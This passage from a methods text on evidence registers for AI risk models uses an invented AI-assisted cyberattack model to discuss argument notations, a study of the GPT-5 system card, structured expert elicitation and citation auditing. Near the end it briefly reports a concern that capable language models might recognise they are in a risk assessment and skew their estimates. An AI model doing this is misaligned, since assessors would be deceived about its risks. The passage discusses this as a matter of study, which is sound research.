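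| C-12: with AI, damage per success stays at $40 million | Bare assumption | None | None; chosen for simplicity, although AI might let criminals demand larger ransoms | Modeller B, 9 March 2026 |
| C-14: with AI, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.12 | Derivation | C-06 × C-08 × C-10 (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5) | The chance of each step assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier ones | Modeller A, 10 March 2026 |

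The entry for C-12 gives a reason for choosing $40 million, but that reason is not evidence that the figure is right. The assumption is explicit in the register, whereas readers could easily miss it in the model's own table.

The inputs to C-14 include a test on ten practice networks and the opinion of five people. C-14 looks like the most secure entry because anyone can check the multiplication, but the word "derivation" means only that the arithmetic is correct, not that the inputs are reliable.

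### Looking up one source

Suppose that someone doubts the laboratory report, D-2. Searching the source column finds C-05 and C-06, and also C-08, because the experts had read the report. Following the derivations from those three entries gives the full list:

| Entry | Value | How it depends on the laboratory report |
|---|---|---|
| C-05, step 1 without AI | 0.4 | Taken from the report |
| C-06, step 1 with AI | 0.6 | Taken from the report |
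| C-08, step 2 with AI | 0.4 | Possibly influenced by it |
| C-13, chance of success without AI | 0.05 | Calculated from C-05 |
| C-14, chance of success with AI | 0.12 | Calculated from C-06 and C-08 |
| C-15, expected damage without AI | $200 million | Calculated from C-13 |
| C-16, expected damage with AI | $960 million | Calculated from C-14 |
| C-17, ratio of the two | 4.8 | Calculated from C-15 and C-16 |

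Seven of the 16 numbers in the model's table, and the headline ratio, depend on one report, D-2. Someone who remembered D-2 as "the AI test" might correct the 0.6 but overlook the baseline. If the laboratory found that the volunteers without AI had actually entered 5 networks, expected damage without AI would rise to $250 million and the ratio would fall to 3.84, but the AI column would not change.

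The link to C-08 is less certain, because the experts may have read the report and ignored it. In a similar example from W3C, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. The modellers would have to ask the experts whether they used the report, or check the reasons they gave at the time.

A search like this takes minutes if the links exist, instead of the six weeks the NRC's staff spent tracing the uses of the Reactor Safety Study.

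### What the established notations capture

Philosophers and engineers devised notations for arguments long before anyone modelled AI risk. These notations show which fields a register needs and which are easy to leave out, even if modellers don't draw the diagrams.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out the oldest of these schemes in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). A claim has grounds (the evidence), a warrant that connects the grounds to the claim, and backing that supports the warrant. A qualifier gives the strength of the conclusion, and a rebuttal gives the conditions under which it would fail. For C-06, the grounds are the 6 entries in 10 attempts, and the warrant is that the practice networks resemble real ones. A survey of companies' defences could be the backing, and the qualifier could be the uncertainty range from ten attempts, 0.26 to 0.88. The scheme suits a single inference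 well, but Toulmin did not design it to connect hundreds of claims or track versions of a source.

According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the structured safety case dates from the 1970s, and notations for its argument followed in the 1990s. In claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), a safety engineer connects claims in a tree, with the main claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and an argument joining each claim to its support. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish evidential steps, where evidence supports a claim directly, from reasoning steps, where smaller claims together support a larger one.

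Bloomfield and colleagues describe five building blocks for these trees. An engineer can divide a claim into parts, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, make it more precise, calculate its value, or support it directly with evidence. Each block can include a "side claim" that justifies the step, similar to Toulmin's warrant. The templates often omit side claims to save space, but Bloomfield and colleagues say a real application would need them in detail.

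Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, maintains the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), in which a claim is a "goal", a reference to evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" explains how smaller goals support a larger one. Separate symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a claim whose support the engineer has not yet developed.

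GSN also lets an engineer attach evidence directly to a goal without an explanation between them. An optional marker on the link can point to a separate argument for trusting the link. SCSC stresses that GSN only documents an argument that someone asserts and does not establish that the argument is true. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) turns the notation into a machine-readable vocabulary, which lets users store such arguments as data and search them.

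PROV, the W3C vocabulary, describes how information was produced, not the argument it supports. It has entities (things such as a report), activities (such as a test) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Relations connect them: an activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and one entity "was derived from" another. For C-06, a modeller would record that the test used ten practice networks and generated the report, that the laboratory was responsible for the test, and that the 0.6 was derived from the report. Special kinds of derivation cover revisions, quotations and primary sources, so PROV could show that a newspaper had copied its figure from a security company. However, W3C deliberately does not define when one entity counts as derived from another, and the PROV record would not show whether the volunteers resembled criminals.

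| Notation | What it captures | What a register has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Toulmin's scheme | The reasoning behind one claim, including its warrant and strength | Links among many claims; versions and dates of sources |
| Claims-arguments-evidence | A tree of claims, arguments and evidence, with side claims | Versions, dates and people; any side claims left out for brevity |
| Goal Structuring Notation | A similar tree, with context, assumptions and unfinished claims | A warrant wherever evidence joins a goal directly; the history of each value |
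| PROV | Origins, processes, people, times and versions | The warrant and the kind of support |

A register that takes its warrants from the argument notations and its history from PROV covers most of what an auditor needs.

### Causal links and support links

An arrow in a causal risk model means that one event can lead to another, as when an attacker enters a network and then takes over its key systems. In a safety case, a link joins a claim to a reason for believing it. The two are easy to confuse when both are drawn as boxes and arrows. If a model claims that an attacker who has entered the network has a 0.4 chance of taking over its key systems, that claim needs its own evidence, because the entry itself does not support the number.

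In a causal model, a second route by which criminals can cause the same harm raises the risk, whereas a second, independent line of evidence for a claim raises confidence in the claim and may not change the risk at all. A causal model can also reasonably contain a loop, since ransoms from successful attacks may pay for further attacks. SCSC forbids loops in a goal structure because a claim that ultimately rests on itself is unsupported.

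Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a single failed claim can invalidate an entire safety case. By contrast, a risk model still produces a result when one of its numbers is unsupported. In the invented risk model, replacing the 0.4 for step 2 with 0.25 changes the result from $960 million to $600 million, and the output doesn't show which number has support.

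A register for a risk model therefore needs at least three kinds of labelled link: causal (step 1 *leads to* step 2), calculation (C-14 *is calculated from* C-06, C-08 and C-10) and support (C-06 *has support from* D-2). A search for everything that depends on a source should follow only the support and calculation links. If it also followed the causal links, doubts about the evidence for step 1 would appear to extend to the 0.5 for step 3, which has separate evidence.

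One document can combine the two structures. A developer might claim in its safety case that expected damage is below a regulator's limit, and cite the risk model as support. An auditor would then follow the argument down to that claim and through the model's calculations to the sources.

### Tracing the claims in a system card

AI developers publish system cards, long documents that describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (2026), Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to reconstruct the argument in OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. Two annotators picked out each statement that the model had or lacked an ability, or that OpenAI had reduced a threat. They settled disagreements with a third expert and linked every claim to the original text. They found 74 claims and inferred 22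 requirements that the claims seemed intended to meet.

The researchers also recorded where their definitions came from. For instance, the card defines "deception", but they had to define "violent attack" themselves. Many registers would benefit from a field for the source of each definition, since two people can agree on a number without agreeing on what it measures.

The claims were spread very unevenly across the requirements. Of the 74 claims, 29 supported the requirement that GPT-5 should have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, while one supported the requirement that it be fair. Many claims supported several requirements, and changing a single claim could affect as many as 10 of the 22 requirements.

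Khuu and colleagues then drew the support for the weapons requirement as a justification diagram, which is related to Toulmin's scheme but simpler, and consists of conclusions, strategies and evidence. The diagram showed that the chemical half of the requirement relied on one threshold assessment and on safeguards, while the biological half had three further strategies concerned with uplift. Safeguards accounted for half of the evidence, so both halves would be much weaker if the safeguards failed. Judged only by its number of claims, the requirement would have seemed the best supported in the card.

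OpenAI did not write the 22 requirements, and Khuu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need interviews to find out whether the card's writers agree with them. Some of the apparent gaps may come from the reconstruction. This is a reason for developers to record the links themselves, since outsiders can only infer what the writers had in mind. The researchers also give the card's length as both 64 and 60 pages. This may be a slip, but readers cannot rely on page references unless they know which copy the references are to.

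### The log in Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues built a workbook in which assessors record their reasoning as they go. For each path from an AI system's characteristics to a harm, assessors enter the steps, the main assumptions with their justification, and the quality and relevance of the evidence. They also note known uncertainties, possible biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed. After completing the assessment, they generate a dated log that preserves every scenario and its rationale. A code records the assessment's depth, the version of the method used, and whether the assessors worked alone or as a team.

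The workbook covers assumptions and reasons well. Its required items include the quality of the evidence but not the page or archived version of a source, so an organisation that uses it should add those fields.

Assessors using the workbook give likelihoods in nine broad bands, the highest covering odds from 1:1 to 1:10. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands to avoid false precision about events that have never happened. But in the invented model, the top band would contain both 0.25 and 0.4 for step 2, a difference worth $360 million a year. Modellers who need to distinguish such values have to keep the underlying number and its support.

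The rules for combining estimates need recording too. Team members make their estimates separately, compare assumptions where their estimates diverge widely, and then keep the highest remaining estimate. A reader who did not know this rule could mistake a deliberately cautious figure for the team's best guess.

Experts who reviewed the framework particularly liked its procedures for documenting uncertainty. When the paper appeared, an early version of the workbook was in initial user testing. The paper does not report a trial in which outsiders retraced an assessment from its log.

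### How finely to divide the claims

According to SCSC, there is no correct number of steps between a claim and its evidence. A practical rule is to split a claim when its parts have different sources, or when one part could change without the other. Splitting further can make the record worse. For example, the modellers could have split Step 1 into three claims, for access by deceptive email, by stolen password and by software flaw. But the laboratory measured only whether volunteers got in, so this would have replaced one measured number with three guesses.

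The system-card study gives a rough idea of how long this work takes. The meetings to agree on the 74 claims took about ten hours over three weeks. If all three people attended throughout, that is 30 person-hours, or about 24 minutes per claim, excluding the annotators' reading time. At that rate, the 18 entries for the invented model would take about 7 person-hours, and a model with 300 entries would take about 120. Modellers who record their own decisions may work faster than outsiders interpreting someone else's document, but they also have to archive sources and write warrants.

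Modellers can save effort by varying the depth of their analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues offer settings that range from a quick look at broad groups of characteristics to a detailed study of single characteristics and their interactions. Even so, the project's web page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, warns that thorough assessments may be difficult for smaller organisations. Engineers can also save effort under SCSC's standard, which allows them to write a recurring argument once as a template and put the details that vary in a table. Modellers could do the same with a warrant shared by ten attack types.

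### Links that explain nothing

Readers may be unable to judge the claims in a register even if every row has a source. In an example from SCSC, the claim is that a plant meets a requirement for "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, and the evidence is simply "Plant design". The design may well contain the necessary information, but readers have to work out which features count as layers and why they are sufficient. SCSC fixes this by adding intermediate claims that explain how the design meets the requirement.

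The fairness requirement in the GPT-5 study has the same weakness. Its diagram is complete, with a conclusion (GPT-5 is fair), a strategy (benchmark the model's biases) and evidence (a result on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering). But Khuu and colleagues observe that the card never defines fairness. Without a definition, nobody can say what score would have shown that GPT-5 was unfair.

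Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. In their example, engineers need to show that their method of judging test results is sound, and their evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that success doesn't show how the method handles the changed ones and may be worth nothing as evidence. When engineers know that a step is incomplete, Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a side claim that reads "something missing here" so the gap stays visible.

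They express the idea with a formula from Kemeny and Oppenheim. Write P(*e* | *c*) for the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) for its probability if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is then

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)].

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for evidence that makes no difference, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer judgments such as "low" or "high" to numbers, but the weight is easy to calculate for the invented test. The claim is that AI raises the chance of step 1 to 0.6, and the rival claim is that the chance stays at 0.4. If practice networks are exactly as hard to enter as real ones, the probability of 6 entries in 10 attempts is 0.25 under the first claim and 0.11 under the second, so the weight is about 0.38.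 If success on practice networks has no connection with success on real ones, the result is equally probable under both claims and the weight is zero. The register would show the same report, page and number in either case, so a reader could tell the two cases apart only from the warrant.

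## Recording estimates made by experts and language models

The entry for step 2 in the invented cyberattack model cites D-3, the record of a session in which five experts gave their opinions. The laboratory report behind step 1 existed before the modellers cited it, but the modellers had to write D-3 themselves, so nobody can later look up anything they left out.

Modellers of AI risk depend heavily on elicitation, the structured procedure for obtaining estimates from experts or language models. Jackson and colleagues think this is partly because tests of AI systems don't measure what modellers need. They warn that relying too much on elicitation moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement, where it is harder to examine.

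### The IDEA protocol

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") protocol for conservation scientists, who often have to make decisions with few data. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then answer again.

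In the first stage, each expert works alone and answers four questions about a quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

People who give a best guess first tend to set their low and high values too close to it. Asking for the extremes first makes them consider the evidence for a very low or very high value.

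An analyst then converts the ranges to a common level of confidence so that the experts can compare them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.4, and the expert is 70 per cent confident that the true value lies between 0.25 and 0.6. To get a 90 per cent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives 0.21 to 0.66. An expert who thinks the converted range is wrong can change it in the second round. The record should also contain the original range, since the expert never stated the converted one.

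In the discussion, a facilitator shows everyone's answers under codenames and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts share evidence and find out whether they understood the question the same way, but they do not have to agree. Each then makes a second, private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates mathematically.

Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average best guess was 10.16 before the experts discussed their answers and 0.32 afterward, and the true figure was 0.14. Only three experts changed their answers. All but one of the first-round guesses were 0.50 or lower, so one expert's guess caused nearly all of the original error.

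*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method and found that pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and that discussion improved the estimates further. Such tests need questions with known answers, but nobody yet knows the true values of most parameters in a catastrophic-risk model.

### SaferAI's version

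Murray and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, build a risk model in six steps. They choose scenarios, break each one into parameters, estimate the baseline without AI, and select indicators of AI ability such as benchmark scores. They then use IDEA to ask experts how AI at different levels of ability would change each parameter, and combine the answers in a simulation.

The experts look at one task from a benchmark and suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They then estimate a parameter for this hypothetical system, such as how likely a criminal group with access to it would be to develop a certain kind of malicious software. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve that links benchmark performance to the parameter. When a developer releases a new system, modellers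 can read a value off the curve without consulting the experts again.

An entry with only "0.4, expert estimate" is incomplete, because a reader can't tell what level of AI ability the experts had in mind. The entry also needs the benchmark, its version and the task. If the value was interpolated between estimates for two tasks, the entry needs the interpolation method too, since no expert gave that number.

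SaferAI departs from the conservation guide in two ways that a record should show. One is that Murray and colleagues always ask all four questions. Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth when asking for the probability of a single event, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability. Keeping the fourth question is defensible because Murray and colleagues' probabilities are success rates averaged over many attempts, and such a rate has a true value that a range can contain or miss.

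The second difference is when the experts see background material. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding it back until after the first round, because experts may anchor on numbers in it, even irrelevant ones. Murray and colleagues provide historical rates, incident reports and similar cases at the start. Their experts begin better informed, but if the first answers agree, the shared material may be the reason. Readers can allow for this only if they know what the experts saw and when.

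The procedure takes experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. To save effort, Murray and colleagues do not estimate AI's effect on any cyberattack step whose baseline chance of success is above 85 per cent. This shortcut is reasonable because AI could raise that chance only a little, but the register should list "AI makes no difference to this step" as an assumption, not an expert estimate.

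### What the record has to keep

The record of an estimate starts with the exact wording of the question. Suppose D-3 contains this one: "Of every 100 attempts in which a criminal group with this AI system has already entered a company's network, in how many would it take over key systems unnoticed?" If the modellers had asked about all attempts, instead of only those in which the group had "already entered" the network, experts with the same beliefs would have answered 24 instead of 40, because only 60 attempts in 100 get past step 1. Using 0.24 for step 2 would count the difficulty of step 1 twice and cut expected damage from $960 million to $576 million. A reader could discover this mistake only from the wording of the question.

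The record should also include each expert's answers from both rounds and the reasons for them. The table shows the best guesses in D-3, which, like the rest of the model, are invented.

| Expert | Declared interest | First guess | Second guess | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Advises the AI system's developer | 0.10 | 0.10 | No change |
| Otter | None | 0.20 | 0.20 | No change |
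| Larch | None | 0.40 | 0.40 | No change |
| Quartz | None | 0.80 | 0.45 | Had overlooked "unnoticed" |
| Slate | Sells network monitoring | 0.85 | 0.50 | Had overlooked "unnoticed" |

Two of the five experts, Quartz and Slate, had misread the question, and the mean fell from 0.47 to 0.33 when they corrected their estimates. The median is 0.40 in both rounds, so a record with only the medians would not show this change. If the record left out the reasons for the change, a reader might suspect that a forceful colleague had persuaded Quartz and Slate to lower their estimates.

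A reader can use the declared interests to test whether they affect the combined estimate. Heron advises the developer and gave the lowest estimate. Without Heron, the median rises only from 0.40 to 0.425, so it hardly depends on whether Heron is biased. The mean rises more, from 0.33 to 0.39.

Analysts usually have to clean the answers as well. According to Hemming and colleagues, experts commonly type numbers into the wrong box or give a proportion instead of a percentage. They recommend asking the expert before correcting anything. If an expert leaves after the first round, they exclude that expert's answers from the final result. A good record contains the uncorrected answers and the names or codenames of those who left, because losing one sceptic can shift a small group's result.

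### The rule for combining answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of an event at 1, 5 and 40 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 15.3 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. A team that keeps the highest estimate, as Wisakanto and colleagues do, would report 40 per cent.

Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 1/99, 5/95 and 40/60. The cube root of their product is about 0.071, which is a probability of 6.6 per cent. This is less than half the arithmetic mean of the same answers. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the expert who said 40 per cent, while the geometric mean gives much more influence to the one who said 1 per cent.

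Researchers have not found a rule that is always best. Studies summarised in NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* suggest that geometric combination works best when experts are independent and well calibrated, meaning that things they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. It performs less well relative to a simple average as the experts become more alike or worse calibrated. Modellers seldom know how well calibrated their experts are on questions about AI, and none of the rules above corrects for experts who all rely on the same sources.

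Modellers should therefore choose a rule before they see the answers, and record the date of that choice, so that they can't pick whichever rule gives the number they prefer. They can also report the results of other rules. For D-3, the median of 0.40 gives expected damage of $960 million a year, the mean of 0.33 gives $792 million, and the geometric mean of odds, about 0.30, gives roughly $725 million. All three are above the $500 million limit used earlier, so in this case the regulator's decision does not depend on the rule.

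The result also depends on when modellers combine the experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives 0.8 for each of two steps in an attack and another gives 0.2 for each. Averaging step by step gives 0.5 for each step, or a 0.25 chance that both succeed. Multiplying each expert's own numbers first gives 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Murray and colleagues use the second method. Each run of their simulation uses the estimates of one randomly chosen expert throughout, which preserves any tendency to be high or low on every step. Elsewhere, they show experts the median during the discussion and take the arithmetic mean of language models' answers. If a record describes estimates only as "combined" or "averaged", readers can't tell which of these methods was used.

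Modellers often fit a smooth curve to each expert's answers before combining them. In one NRC project, the fitted curves may have hidden cases where the evidence supported two competing explanations, one implying a low probability and the other a high one. If the analysts keep the original answers, a later reader can still find these cases.

### How the nuclear industry documents judgement

In the 1980s, two large studies used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute later sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better way of using experts. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes the current version of the committee's process, which has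 four levels of increasing complexity and cost. The NRC's 2024 elicitation guidance adapts the process to other technical questions.

SSHAC separates jobs that IDEA leaves to the same people. Resource experts present data but make no estimates. Proponent experts make estimates and defend them against challenges. Technical integrators then combine the estimates. A full process has three workshops, one to examine the data, one to obtain the estimates and one to question the combined result.

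In a SSHAC study, the integrators try to represent the "center, body, and range" of views in the technical community, including views that nobody on the panel holds. This protects the result from an unrepresentative panel, but it also makes the integrators' judgement part of the evidence. Anyone with the experts' answers and the combining rule can reproduce an IDEA result, but a SSHAC result may depend on the integrators' reasons for giving one view more weight than another, so the record has to include those reasons.

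NRC requires integrators to preserve each expert's input, explain why they chose their method of combining the inputs, and show how outlying views affect the result. The final report also lists the data that the experts considered but did not use. The panel says how long its judgement is likely to remain valid and what should prompt an update. AI risk modellers would benefit from doing the same, since an estimate of what criminals can do with AI may be out of date within months.

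Independent peer reviewers attend the workshops and comment while there is still time to correct mistakes. Training also affects experts' estimates. NRC quotes a participant in one elicitation who had entered numbers with "no idea what they actually meant". After training on very low probabilities, the experts gave more consistent answers. A record should therefore include what training the experts had before they gave the estimates that were used.

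The two traditions disagree about whether to name experts publicly. Hemming and colleagues recommend codenames, which protect experts' privacy and make it easier to give an unpopular answer. NRC wants experts to stand behind their judgements in public and disclose potential conflicts of interest. The record for D-3 combines the two approaches by listing each expert's declared interest beside a codename. In a field as small as AI risk, colleagues might still recognise the expert listed as an adviser to a developer. The modellers could therefore publish a list of the panel's members and their interests, but reveal who gave which answer only to an auditor.

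### SaferAI's test of a reviewer

In the trial described earlier, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline estimates, and a reviewer objected to all three. They published the original figures, the false ones and the comments, so readers can judge the test.

| Step of the attack | Original best guess | False best guess | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
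| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collect files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

Murray and colleagues conclude that in each case the reviewer's view was closer to the original than to the false figure. The comments support this for the first and third steps. For the second, the reviewer gave no number, and "a little high" could mean the reviewer favoured 85 per cent, which is closer to the false 90 than to the original 70.

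If the reviewer has the same chance *p* of noticing each false estimate, independently of the others, the chance of noticing all three is *p*³. For *p* = 0.37 this is about 0.05, so a reviewer who misses nearly two-thirds of false estimates would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Catching all three therefore rules out only detection rates below about 37 per cent, at the one-sided 95 per cent level. To rule out rates below 90 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch 29 false estimates in a row, and the result would still apply only to one person working on one kind of attack.

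The task was easier than ordinary review because Murray and colleagues had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, and had moved three best guesses by 20 to 65 percentage points. They do not report what the reviewer thought of the nine unaltered estimates. A reviewer who objected to everything would also have caught all three errors, so the result is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. A stronger test would use several reviewers and smaller errors, and would report the response to every estimate.

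### Language models as estimators

Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and a month of their time is expensive. Skilled general forecasters might replace some of them, but Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether forecasters can judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack. Some modellers have used language models instead.

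Murray and colleagues have a language model analyse a benchmark task and describe what else a system could do if it could solve that task. They then give the model this analysis and the details of the attack, and ask it to set a plausible range, criticise its own reasoning and settle on a probability. They repeat this with five invented expert profiles, such as a "red team operator" who breaks into companies' networks to test their defences, and average the five answers.

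In 2025, their colleagues Quarks and others compared these estimates with those of two groups of human experts. The language model's estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of one group. The two human groups differed, so this agreement does not show which estimates were right. The language model also ranked tasks sensibly by difficulty and predicted more risk from more capable AI. Its estimates of AI's effect differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when Murray and colleagues switched between two benchmarks of similar abilities. These results show that the model's estimates are consistent but not that they are accurate, because estimates that were always half the true value would be just as consistent.

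In a 2026 review, Jackson and colleagues call the high correlations between language models' estimates and human estimates promising, but say that nobody has shown the models' estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. They also describe related work in which Selby and colleagues used language models to supply starting probabilities for statistical models. The answers favoured well-documented settings and varied between language models. ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, could help to show whether such estimates are accurate, but at the time of the review it had not covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

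Asking AI systems to estimate the risk from AI is also circular. A language model may misjudge what systems like itself can do, and may do so in the same way under all five expert profiles. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that serve some other aim. When Murray and colleagues compared estimates of total harm, the language model rated AI systems that had mastered a benchmark of hacking puzzles as much less useful to criminals than the human experts did. It gave a good reason, that puzzles are not real attacks. But a bias in favour of AI would also lower its estimates, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

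Jackson and colleagues do not think this rules out language models, given how few human experts there are, and suggest combining them with human oversight. They also expect policymakers to trust language-model estimates less than human ones, even when they are equally accurate. A register should therefore label language-model estimates separately, so that nobody mistakes five profiles of one language model for five people.

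The record for a language model can be more complete than one for a person. It should include the model's name and version, the date, the full prompts and profiles, the settings and every answer. Small details of the prompt may change the estimates. For example, Murray and colleagues tell the language model that it has been overconfident in the past and that it should assume the date is June 2025. The modellers should also log the runs they discarded, because they can easily rerun a prompt until the answer looks right, which would be impractical with a human panel.

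Some of these estimates will eventually be testable. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of a cyberattack. If modellers record human and language-model estimates separately before such an experiment, they can check which were closer to the results.

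## Checking that the sources support the claims

An entry in an evidence register can name a source, a page and a warrant and still be wrong, because the source may not contain what the modeller took from it. An auditor therefore has to read the source. Such errors are common even in peer-reviewed science. According to *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2 per cent of cases, the cited article did not support the statement. In another 11.1 per cent, readers could interpret the article in other ways, including the opposite one.

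### Following a number to its first source

Suppose an auditor picks entry C-04 from the register of the invented cyberattack model. The entry gives 8 attempts a year for a criminal group with AI. The modellers got this figure by raising 5 attempts by 60 per cent, citing a trade magazine that reported a 60 per cent rise in attacks because of AI. The magazine did print that figure, so an auditor who checked quickly would pass the entry.

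The magazine's reporter took the figure from a press release, which summarised a survey of company security managers. The auditor keeps tracing the figure until they reach the people who collected the data. In the survey, 60 per cent of managers expected AI to bring more attacks. One of the later sources had misreported that share of managers as a rise in attacks.

At the first source, the auditor compares the claim with the evidence on wording, population, date and strength. C-04 fails on all four. It counts attempts, but the survey counted managers. Those managers knew about their own companies, whereas the model is about criminal groups. The survey is three years old and predates the AI system in the model. The modellers also entered the managers' expectation as a fact.

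A claim can match its source and still be wrong, so auditors should trace important claims back to the data. In 2007 the IPCC reported that 55 per cent of the Netherlands was below sea level. The figure came from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which later admitted supplying the wrong wording. The agency should have written that 55 per cent of the country was at risk of flooding, with 26 per cent below sea level and another 29 per cent exposed to river floods. An auditor who only compared the IPCC's sentence with the agency's text would have missed the error.

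Dates matter especially for AI. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had published a new risk report. It raised the company's estimate of the risk of misalignment (AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". A modeller who cites Anthropic for "very low" therefore has to give the date of the risk report and the threat it concerned.

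After the comparison, the auditor grades the support. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Meaning | What the first source for C-04 might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Evidence for the claim as worded, or for something stronger | Police records in which groups with AI average 8 attempts a year |
| Partial | Evidence for a weaker or narrower claim | The same records, but for only 2 of the 25 groups |
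| None | Nothing that bears on the claim | The survey of managers |
| Contrary | Evidence against the claim | Police records in which groups with AI make fewer, better planned attempts |

C-04 is rated "none" for support. The figure of 8 attempts may still be right, but the modellers have to find another source for it or relabel the entry as a bare assumption. If attempts stay at 5 instead of rising to 8, expected damage with AI falls from $960 million to $600 million a year.

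Competent people can disagree about a grade. In 2007 the IPCC reported that rain-fed crop yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50 per cent by 2020, citing a think tank's policy paper. Robert Watson, a former IPCC chairman, could see no data that supported the claim. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which had used it, replied that the paper drew on official studies from the countries concerned and that the chapter's authors had examined it thoroughly. A second auditor should therefore grade some of the same entries without seeing the first auditor's grades.

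### How many claims to check

An auditor can check all 18 entries for the invented model. With 300 entries, it makes sense to check every claim that could change the decision, alone or together with others, and a random sample of the rest. The claims that could change the decision are like the key assumptions in nuclear practice. They need to be checked individually because, if one of them is faulty, a random sample of 60 entries out of 300 has only a one-in-five chance of including it.

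A computer should draw the sample from the remaining entries. Modellers would be tempted to offer their best entries, and auditors choosing by hand tend to pick ones that look odd or easy to check. The auditor decides in advance what counts as a fault, such as a grade of "none" or "contrary".

If a proportion *p* of entries is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of *n* is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 60 entries and a fault rate of 5 per cent, that chance is 0.95^60, or about 0.046. An auditor who finds no faults in 60 entries can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 5 per cent. This is the 3/*N* rule used earlier for accident-free reactor years. At the same confidence level, a register of 300 could still contain as many as 13 faulty entries.

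Six faults in 60 entries give a best estimate of 10 per cent for the fault rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 20 per cent. The modellers could therefore have been fairly careful, or they could have got one entry in five wrong. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. The ecology check was about five times as large, and its 22 or so unsupported citations give an interval of roughly 5 to 11 per cent.

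If the 240 unchecked entries have the same fault rate as the sample, they contain about 24 more faults. Correcting the six already found is therefore not enough, and the auditor should enlarge the sample or send the whole register back.

These figures assume that the auditor notices every fault in the sample. If the auditor notices only four in five, the upper limit after a clean sample rises from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

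### The glacier date

In its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It also projected that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The IPCC cited a 2005 report by the Nepal programme of WWF, the conservation organisation.

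WWF's report did contain the first sentence, nearly word for word, with "likelihood" misspelled as "livelihood". WWF attributed it to a 1999 report from an International Commission for Snow and Ice working group chaired by Syed Hasnain. WWF also cited a June 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an email interview with Hasnain. The article gave his study as the basis for a warning that the central and eastern Himalayas could lose all their glaciers by 2035 if the ice kept shrinking at the same rate. Both WWF and *New Scientist* were referring to Hasnain's report, which was unpublished and gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance.

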